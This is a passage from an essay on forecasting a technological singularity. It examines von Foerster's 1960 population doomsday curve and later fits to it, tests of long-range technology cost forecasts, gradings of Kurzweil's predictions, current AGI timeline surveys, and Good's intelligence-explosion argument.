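| Curve | AIC | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three S-curves | 168.6 | 3% |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.9 | 15% |
| Single S-curve | 371.1 | 50% |
| Exponential | 443.7 | 35% |

The plain exponential fits badly, and the researchers treat this as a strong refutation of the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But analysts also use a formula called the log-periodic power law for stock market bubbles, in which prices rise ever faster towards a critical date, and it has almost the same AIC as the researchers' own model. By that score, the data hardly favour growth that levels off over growth that accelerates until it breaks down. The average error does favour the three S-curves, though it gives great weight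 to the early years, when the count was small.

The predicted ceiling is also uncertain, because it depends on how the data are grouped before fitting. The researchers fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them. For 2023, these curves add up to about 770 systems, almost exactly the value of the curve fitted to the total. Their ceilings, however, add up to about 1,250, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,740, almost 40 percent higher.

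As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the number of AI research papers, and its midpoint also fell around 2024. This supports their estimate of when activity slows, but neither series measures what AI systems can do. If leading systems become more expensive to build, companies may release fewer of them while each new one is more capable. The number of well-known systems could then level off even though their abilities were improving as fast as before.

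The fitted waves also resemble the chain Kurzweil describes. Their ceilings are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, so the second wave was four times as large as the first, and the third was 26 times as large as the second. The time between midpoints fell from 36 years to 31. Two transitions are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign of slowing in these two. The researchers found that each new wave began before the last had ended, and they expect a further breakthrough in the long term. If growth continues past 2040, they could attribute it to a fourth wave, so their forecast cannot be proven wrong unless someone first defines what counts as a fundamental breakthrough.

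## A singularity predicted for 13 November 2026

A population forecast is easier to check than one based on milestones, because governments count people, while forecasters can disagree about what qualifies as a milestone. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite around that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Few extrapolated singularities have had such an exact date, and this one has now passed. The world has about 8.3 billion people, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

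Von Foerster was partly joking. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that 13 November was his birthday. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe in a literal infinity and used the equation to get attention. But the data, the fit and the argument behind them were real.

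### Why a larger population might grow faster

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd each other, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might be better at overcoming hazards, and would therefore grow at a higher percentage rate. If N is the population and a is its growth rate, their assumption is

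dN/dt = aN, with a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Together these give dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). The power of N is greater than one, so growth is hyperbolic. Adding up the time that the population takes to get from N to infinity at date t₀ gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), so N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted them best:

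N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Because k is close to 1 (0.99), the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it doubles each time the number of years left falls by about half. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that 17, and so on.

The authors defended the date by claiming that earlier rulers could have predicted it from the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about 10 years. Most of the improvement comes from being closer to the date, since each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time that was left.

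### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the recorded population. Most of the recorded figures come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the last is the World Bank's count for mid-2023.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
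| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed too low. Its predictions for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than those of many demographers, according to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the curve in about 1993, although Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still places it ahead in 1994.

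The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula implied average annual population growth of 1.7 percent from 1960 to 1974, 2.1 percent from 1974 to 1987 and 3 percent from 1987 to 2000. Recorded growth averaged 2.1, 1.7 and 1.5 percent. Growth was slowing when the formula required it to speed up, but the population had risen so far above the predicted curve in the 1960s that it stayed above it for decades.

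The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it then. He said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Johansen and Sornette date the peak to 1970, but either way the acceleration had ended long before 1987. Anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the theory was doing well after its central assumption had failed.

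That assumption was wrong about why the population was growing. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population grew because medicine, hygiene and better food production kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer of them, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Cooperation and technology reduced deaths, as von Foerster expected, but they also made smaller families possible and attractive.

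### Projection or forecast

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call von Foerster's work ridiculous and manifestly absurd, according to Ámbito's *Una ecuación matemática anticipó el fin del mundo para noviembre de 2026* (2026). The demographer Ansley Coale joined the debate with a letter in 1961, Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports. Von Foerster answered his critics in earnest. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that he wrote a withering reply to one letter, then learned that its author was joking and had to revise the reply in a hurry.

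Some critics objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. Around 1960 the world had about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so the population could not have grown by more than 3.5 percent a year even if nobody had died. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1999. Even with a worldwide birth rate of 50 per 1,000, as high as in the countries with the largest families, the population could not have kept up with the formula after 2007. Four years before the predicted date, the population would have had to grow by 25 percent a year.

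In April 1962, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published another article in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection shows what would happen under certain assumptions, such as constant birth and death rates, while a forecast is a projection whose assumptions the forecaster considers likely to hold. Official agencies often prefer to publish projections, which leaves readers responsible if they treat them as forecasts.

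The 1960 paper is partly a projection and partly a forecast. Its subtitle projects what will happen if the population grows as it has in the past. But the text also makes forecasts. It claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and it expresses considerable confidence that technology will feed everyone for at least three more generations. Calling the paper a projection answers the objection that the population did not become infinite, but past growth still could not have continued until 2026, as the projection assumes.

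### Whether people averted it

The authors proposed averting doomsday with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population steady as a thermostat does a room's temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half, or slightly more than two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so people appear to have followed the advice and avoided the disaster.

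A self-defeating forecast of this kind can look exactly like a false alarm. Telling them apart requires finding out whether people heard the warning, changed their behaviour because of it, and prevented the outcome by doing so.

*Time* and *The New York Times* covered the paper. Ámbito reports that a Canadian parliamentary committee cited it in 1963 and that it was cited in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court in 1971. The paper was part of a wider alarm about overpopulation, which the biologist Paul Ehrlich spread further with *The Population Bomb* in 1968.

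The evidence that the warning caused the change is much weaker. Growth peaked within a few years of the paper, too soon for its readers to have had much influence on births around the world. Some governments later acted out of fear of overpopulation. In China, the number of children per woman fell by more than half during the 1970s, when the state campaigned for smaller families. But it also fell steeply in Brazil, where the government had no policy to limit births. The alarm probably hastened the decline in some countries, but much of it would have happened anyway.

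If the birth rate had stayed at 35 per 1,000 from 1960 onwards, and the death rate had been at today's level of about 8 per 1,000 throughout, the population would have grown by 2.7 percent a year and reached about 18 billion by November 2026. That is more than twice the actual number and might have caused great hardship. Lower birth rates prevented that growth, but the singularity would not have happened even without them.

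MacEachern points out that the paper did not say how births should be controlled, so readers could take it as support for voluntary birth control or for coercion. A warning can therefore do harm even when the danger is imaginary. On 13 November 2026, researchers at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The 1960 case suggests that the effect of a warning depends on the remedy people choose as well as on the accuracy of the date.

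### Later dates from similar curves

By 2001 world population was clearly below von Foerster's curve, but Johansen and Sornette thought the curve reflected a real pattern. They fitted similar formulas to world population, world economic output and several stock market indices, and concluded that all were heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

The date depends heavily on the formula. When they fitted both the date and the power in a simple formula for population, they got 2078. They then added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the singularity approaches. The best fit gave 2056, but a second solution gave 2079. To test the result, they repeated the calculation after dropping some of the oldest or newest data, or adding a point for 1999. Seven of the eight versions agreed reasonably well and are the basis for the range of ten years. The exception was the version that stopped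 at 1970. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of von Foerster's formula, adds that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17. Because the record allows any date from 2030 to 2100, it is of very little use for forecasting when the event will happen.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing for thirty years. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity because friction and finite size smooth it out, much as a spinning coin settles faster and faster until air and the table stop it. On this view, the slowdown is a sign that the transition to a new regime has begun. This is reasonable physics, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because both faster and slower growth count as support for it.

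Their stock market forecast is easier to check. They expected the Dow Jones index to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to grow to two and a half times its May 2024 level in less than three years.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted 1/N, which shows more clearly where the pattern holds. If N is hyperbolic with k equal to 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. His plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and points to 2030. Before 1700, however, the population followed a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. A forecast made from that curve in the time of Elizabeth I would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries, not by the 110 years that von Foerster claimed. The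 pattern therefore covers about three hundred years, rather than the two thousand it seemed to cover. Yakovenko attributes the change from the slower curve to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

After 2000 the points rise above the line, so 1/N never reaches zero. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak. Near the present, his formula for the population in billions is approximately

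N = 263 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

For years far from 2030, this formula gives almost the same values as the hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root is zero, and the population reaches its maximum, which he puts at 8.23 billion. He argues that the human lifespan sets the limit, since the time scale of social change cannot keep shrinking below the length of a single life.

The world's population has probably already passed the forecast maximum of 8.23 billion. The World Bank's count was 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and at the recent growth of about 70 million people a year, it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. Popular Science gives a figure of 8.3 billion, which is also above the maximum, though it may come from the United Nations, whose recent figures are slightly higher than the World Bank's.

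The decline after the peak is even less plausible. The formula is symmetrical, so the population would have to fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. About 60 million people now die each year. Even if an ageing population raised that to 90 million, births would have to fall from about 130 million a year to 15 million. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports that the United Nations instead expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

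Yakovenko notes that the United Nations has been moving its projected peak closer to the present, and he allows that his own could be a decade or two late. But his formula puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at 1.6 percent a year, whereas growth actually peaked at over 2 percent some thirty years earlier. Like von Foerster's curve in 1987, it matches the size of the population better than the process that produces it.

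### From more people to more ideas

Economists have proposed a more specific reason for hyperbolic growth than cooperation in general. In 1993 Michael Kremer argued that a larger population has more people who might invent something useful to everyone. Johansen and Sornette set out his model in three equations, where L is the population, A is technology, Y is total output and the other letters are constants:

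Y/L = ȳ

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

dA/dt = BLA

The first equation says that output per person stays at the subsistence level ȳ, because people turn any surplus into more children. In the second, α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the population without better technology less than doubles output. The third says that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The first two equations make L grow (1 − α)/α times as fast as A in percentage terms, and combining this with the third gives

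dL/dt = ((1 − α)/α) × BL²

This is the hyperbola again, with k equal to 1. Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in proportion to population over most of the past million years. His model also fits a natural experiment. After rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world, technology advanced faster in the regions with more people. This is better evidence of causation than a curve alone, although there were only a few regions to compare and they differed in many ways besides population.

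Other models fit economic history without a singularity. The economist Robin Hanson described world output as a sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. Under his account, a forecaster would expect either steady growth or another sudden jump, with no fixed date. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman added random shocks to a model of world output with accelerating growth, so it gives a range of possible dates for a singularity.

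The first equation in Kremer's loop stopped holding once people used higher output to live better instead of raising more children, so better technology no longer produced a faster-growing population. Alexander (2019) therefore describes 1960 as the year the singularity "was cancelled", and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers.

The effect of population on technology may also have weakened. Kremer's third equation implies that technology should now be improving 2.8 times as fast as in 1960, because there are 2.8 times as many people. Yet output per person has grown more slowly in recent decades than in the 1960s. Output is an imperfect measure of technology, but the comparison suggests that ideas have become harder to find. If so, adding researchers would not be enough to restore the old acceleration.

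## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Von Foerster's curve stayed close to the world's population for three decades and then missed it by tens of billions. To learn how far to trust other extrapolations, researchers need to test a forecasting rule on many trends of the same kind, rather than rely on one failure, and the rule must use only what people knew at the time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of technology costs against historical records. They gathered yearly cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose cost had clearly fallen. They then picked a date in the past, forecast the following years using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

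### How error grows with distance

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In the simplest version of the model, it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is the shock, which has a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. In an ordinary trend-line model, costs return to the line after a disturbance, but in a random walk, a shortage that raises the cost by 20 percent also raises the forecast for every later year by 20 percent.

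Suppose the record contains m yearly changes. The forecaster estimates the drift by dividing the total change by m, then extends it τ years ahead. Two things can go wrong. The estimated drift may differ from the true one, and an error in the drift grows in proportion to τ. New shocks also accumulate during those τ years. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and each new shock adds K², so the variance of the forecast error is

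K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Over short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from shocks. Uncertainty about the trend contributes just as much when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, and it contributes more over longer horizons.

Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes, to get as many test cases as possible. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year, and a carry-over of 63 percent matched the errors well.

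They applied the model to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year, K was 0.15, and the record contained 33 yearly changes. The table shows what this implies 10 and 40 years ahead, with prices in 2013 dollars.

| | 10 years ahead (2023) | 40 years ahead (2053) |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated shocks, τ | 10 | 40 |
| Error in the drift, τ²/m | 3.0 | 48.5 |
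| Standard error, 0.15 × √(τ + τ²/m) | 0.54, or a factor of 1.7 | 1.41, or a factor of 4.1 |
| Standard error with carry-over | 0.73, or a factor of 2.1 | 1.93, or a factor of 6.9 |
| Central forecast | 30 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 95 percent range with carry-over | 7 cents to $1.29 | 0.03 cents to 71 cents |

The chance that modules cost more than in 2013 falls from about 8 percent after 10 years to 2 percent after 40, but the size of the price change becomes much less certain. The highest price in the forecast range is 18 times the lowest after 10 years and more than 2,000 times the lowest after 40. In 2023, modules sold on world markets for somewhat less than the central forecast, but well within the range.

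Forecasters of a singularity want a date more than a price. Dividing the standard error of a price forecast by the trend's yearly change gives a rough margin of error in years. If the trend reaches a given price in 40 years, the margin is about 19 years for solar modules and 6 years for transistors, whose cost fell by about 40 percent a year. Rapid progress does not always make dates as precise as they are for transistors, because technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks.

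These margins are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's main tests stopped at 20 years, so a 40-year margin is an extrapolation. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. They also chose their 53 technologies with hindsight. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known to leave it out.

The model also treats time as the only cause of progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) estimates errors for a rival method that ties cost to cumulative production. If costs fall because production accumulates, anyone forecasting a date must also forecast production.

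### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most describe products and habits, so grading them requires judgement.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute sought outside opinions. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A colleague recruited another group of volunteers through the volunteering website Youtopia.

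Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12 percent of the statements true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide about the rest.

| Year predicted | Graders | Number of predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
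|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as one prediction marks it wrong. Armstrong listed it as two, and one volunteer, who questioned the split, marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. Kurzweil's own count has also varied. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes an assessment in which he found 108 predictions in the same book and called 102 of them entirely or essentially correct.

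Graders also disagreed about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards. He counted this as correct because music players, cameras and phones contain computers. One critic took "portable computers" to mean laptops and called the prediction false. Kurzweil has a reasonable case, since his prediction covered devices that make phone calls and give directions, and the distinction between a phone and a computer has since come to matter less.

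His case is weaker for predictions that something would be common. He defended the claim that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" by pointing out that makers of image sensors stacked their circuits. He also cited analysts who expected one leading type of stacked chip to reach 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015, which is not common use and would have come six years late. His evidence often showed that a product existed, but the prediction required many people to have it.

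Kurzweil counted predictions that came true a few years late as essentially correct, arguing that he had made them for decades rather than single years. That standard is fair for judging whether he foresaw the direction of technology, but not its timing. Allowing a few years of delay on a ten-year forecast also obscures how errors grow over longer horizons, and the grades for his 2019 predictions were much worse than those for 2009.

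The volunteers, in turn, may have been too harsh. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that they might not have known about some new products, and that people with no stake in Kurzweil's reputation would read his vague statements less charitably than he did. Even so, the two groups of volunteers gave assessments much closer to each other's than to Kurzweil's.

The percentages in the table don't measure forecasting skill, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* mixes easy predictions with hard ones, and the volunteers who graded them for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were told to ignore the difference. A prediction that people will breathe oxygen would therefore count as true. The volunteers gave their best average grade for 2019 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue.

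Many of the predictions also depend on one another. For example, predictions of faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster phones are mostly the same prediction. Armstrong thought that even a 30 percent success rate was far better than chance for statements this specific, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. His comparison with chance is an impression, because nobody has worked out how many such statements a well-informed guesser would get right.

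### Trends and what people do with them

Kurzweil was better at predicting that measured trends would continue than at predicting how people would use the resulting technology. *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) contains both kinds of forecast. He was confident that computing would keep accelerating after Moore's law ended. He also predicted that "by 2009, computers will disappear" into glasses and clothing, that displays would write images directly onto the retina, and that visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world.

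Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, though more slowly than Ray Kurzweil forecast, but people still looked at screens in 2009. His predictions for 2019 also failed on interfaces. The volunteers who rated them were unanimous on only five, which they judged false, and all five concerned virtual reality or touch at a distance. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes.

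Kurzweil could not have worked out from hardware trends when people would change their habits. He expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was good enough by then, but most people preferred to meet in person. The pandemic, which no trend in internet speeds could have predicted, moved them online within weeks in 2020. Armstrong had told his volunteers to ignore the pandemic, so the predictions counted as false.

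In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, counts the book among the most famous and respected of its kind. Richard Albright evaluated the list in 2002 and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in every other field. He thought the computing forecasts did well because they relied on long, steady trends in the underlying technology.

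A steady trend helps only if the forecaster measures it correctly. In his 2002 remarks, Kurzweil said that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the gain would exceed a year every year within ten years. People who live to see that could in principle keep postponing death. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu found, in *Futurist predictions*, that the gain around 2001 was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths, which does not make the longest lives longer. Life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line since 1950, with signs of flattening, so Kurzweil was extrapolating an acceleration that was not in the data.

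Predictions about software's abilities fall somewhere in between. A reader who compared the results for both years said Kurzweil was badly wrong about carbon nanotube hardware but fairly good on speech recognition, machine translation and neural networks. Many of these abilities became practical only shortly before 2019. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have foreseen them by extending the methods then in use, which suggests that Kurzweil's confidence in cheaper computing helped him more than close knowledge of those methods would have.

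No one has graded predictions about trends separately from predictions about uses, so the comparison relies on examples. One person searched the 2019 grades for types of prediction that tended to succeed or fail together and found no dominant pattern.

### Dates within a lifetime

Forecasters who hope to benefit from a technology may predict that it will arrive within their lifetimes. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted mind uploading and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two matched for each person. The writer Kevin Kelly later generalised this into the claim that people who make favourable predictions about future technology mostly date them just within their own lifetimes. He called it the Maes-Garreau law, after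 Maes and Joel Garreau, author of *Radical Evolution*.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the proposed law that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own expected lives. From a database of 257 predictions about AI, they used 95 that could be compared with the predictor's life expectancy. They found no cluster of predicted dates around the end of the predictor's expected life, and many dates fell well before or well after it.

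Maes's result could also arise if forecasters of any age tend to predict AI about two decades ahead. More than a third of those in the database expected it about 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. A date that far off is near enough to be interesting but distant enough that forecasters don't have to explain how AI will be achieved. Middle-aged forecasters who chose such an interval would often name a year near their seventieth birthday, whether or not they hoped to live forever.

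The test does not quite refute Maes's claim, because she asked about uploading and the 95 predictions were about AI. People can welcome intelligent machines without expecting the machines to save their lives, so wishful thinking may affect forecasts of uploading more. But her evidence came from a small group of colleagues, and nobody has tested the claim on a large set of uploading forecasts.

Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, does not fit the simple version. He turned seventy in 2018, and will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. His forecasts of longer life fit much better with the habit of placing an event a similar number of years ahead. In 2001 he expected that within ten years life expectancy would start rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was 13 years away, slightly further than the original ten.

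### Studies of other forecasters

Luu selected Kurzweil and the others he graded from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out several whose predictions were too vague to grade or concerned events too far in the future. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, on a list of his predictions from Wikipedia. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

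For comparison, Luu added people he remembered as being right. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu concluded that good forecasters knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes, while poor ones applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

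Luu gives a persuasive example from around 2000, when chips were improving faster than Moore's law and Kurzweil took this as a sign of double exponential growth. Engineers knew that chip makers were racing to beat a published industry schedule and could not keep it up for long. They also expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu recalls that this was so widely known that lecturers discussed it in undergraduate classes.

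His comparison of the two groups is weaker evidence. He chose the good forecasters because he remembered their successes, so they were bound to score well, and he was less likely to think of equally knowledgeable people who had been wrong. Caplan's perfect score raises another problem. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen will usually be right, but will miss the dramatic events that people need forecasts to prepare for.

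Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favourable conclusion. He commissioned a review of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and decided in 2022 that the record of futurists seemed fine. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the reasoning behind five cases, including Kurzweil's book and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped for significant progress towards intelligent machines in a single summer. Five famous cases can't show how often such arguments fail, though they can reveal how an argument went wrong.

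Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence because the foundation wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that past exercises teach little about this, for several reasons:

- Forecasters often wrote too imprecisely for anyone to judge the result.
- Even where they were precise, the facts needed to check them may be hard to find.
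- They rarely stated how confident they were.
- In most cases, nobody can compare their results with those of a simple rule, so nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were.
- Forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate.
- Few studies were designed to show what makes a forecaster accurate.

Modis's milestone dates and the 1960 population formula were unusually easy to check, but even Rees's carefully worded bet ended without a clear winner. Leaving out probabilities makes forecasts just as hard to grade. If someone gives ten events a 30 percent chance each and three of them happen, the probabilities were accurate, but a grader who treats each forecast as a prediction that the event will happen will count seven failures.

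Farmer and Lafond avoided most of these problems by forecasting costs. They used a simple rule to produce numerical forecasts with stated margins of error, so other forecasters can try to beat the rule. But their method applies only to quantities with years of measurements. For other questions, Open Philanthropy decided to record numerical long-range forecasts about its own work and wait for the results.

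### How 2029 compares with current forecasts

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that by 2029 machines will routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a strict version by 2029, with three judges who each question the candidates for two hours. Machines have already passed much easier versions. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a character.

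Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute both publish forecasts that can be compared with his. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's results from June 2026. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions in July 2026.

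| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a written Turing test, solves language puzzles, does well in a school mathematics exam and learns an old video game. |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | A machine passes a strict Turing test. |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a model car, answers exam questions in many subjects and writes programs. |
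| Superforecasters on the panel | 2047 | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. |
| Experts on the panel | 2050 | The same |

Differing definitions probably account for most of the 22-year gap between the earliest and latest dates. Kurzweil's forecast looks slightly late compared with the forecast on one Metaculus question and some twenty years too early compared with the panel's. On the harder Metaculus question, he is in a substantial minority. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in February Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033.

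The panel's members gave their dates on the assumption that such AI arrives before 2100, and their median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. They therefore see roughly a 40 percent chance of it arriving by 2050, and their even-odds date is later.

The question's wording adds a further delay, because it asks when most of the panel will agree that general AI exists, and people may argue about that for years after it arrives. Readers can easily confuse predictions of other people's opinions with predictions of events. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, describes an error of this kind over another survey question, which led the institute to revise its report.

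There is some evidence that the panel's members are too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. But those forecasts looked only a few years ahead and concerned test scores, which have improved much faster than the ability to do a whole job. The errors are therefore a poor guide to how many years to subtract from 2050.

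## Whether self-improving AI makes a singularity predictable

Most forecasts of a singularity extend a trend, on the assumption that whatever drove past progress will keep working in the same way. Forecasters can instead start with what causes progress and work out what would happen if one of those causes changed. Until recently, people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems took over the work, the supply of researchers would depend on how good and how cheap those systems were, and progress might speed up in a way that no one could predict from past trends.

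Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, observes that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Such data can show only a process that is already under way, while an intelligence explosion would start once machines could improve themselves. A forecaster therefore has to show separately that self-improvement works and measure how strong its effect is.

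### Good's argument in steps

Good described the mechanism in his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. With a step that Chalmers spells out, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
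3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, so each generation can produce a more intelligent one.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But step 5 also requires the second machine to be a better designer than the first machine, which designed it, and not merely better than people. The argument also leaves open how much better each generation will be and how long it will take to build, so nobody can derive a date from it.

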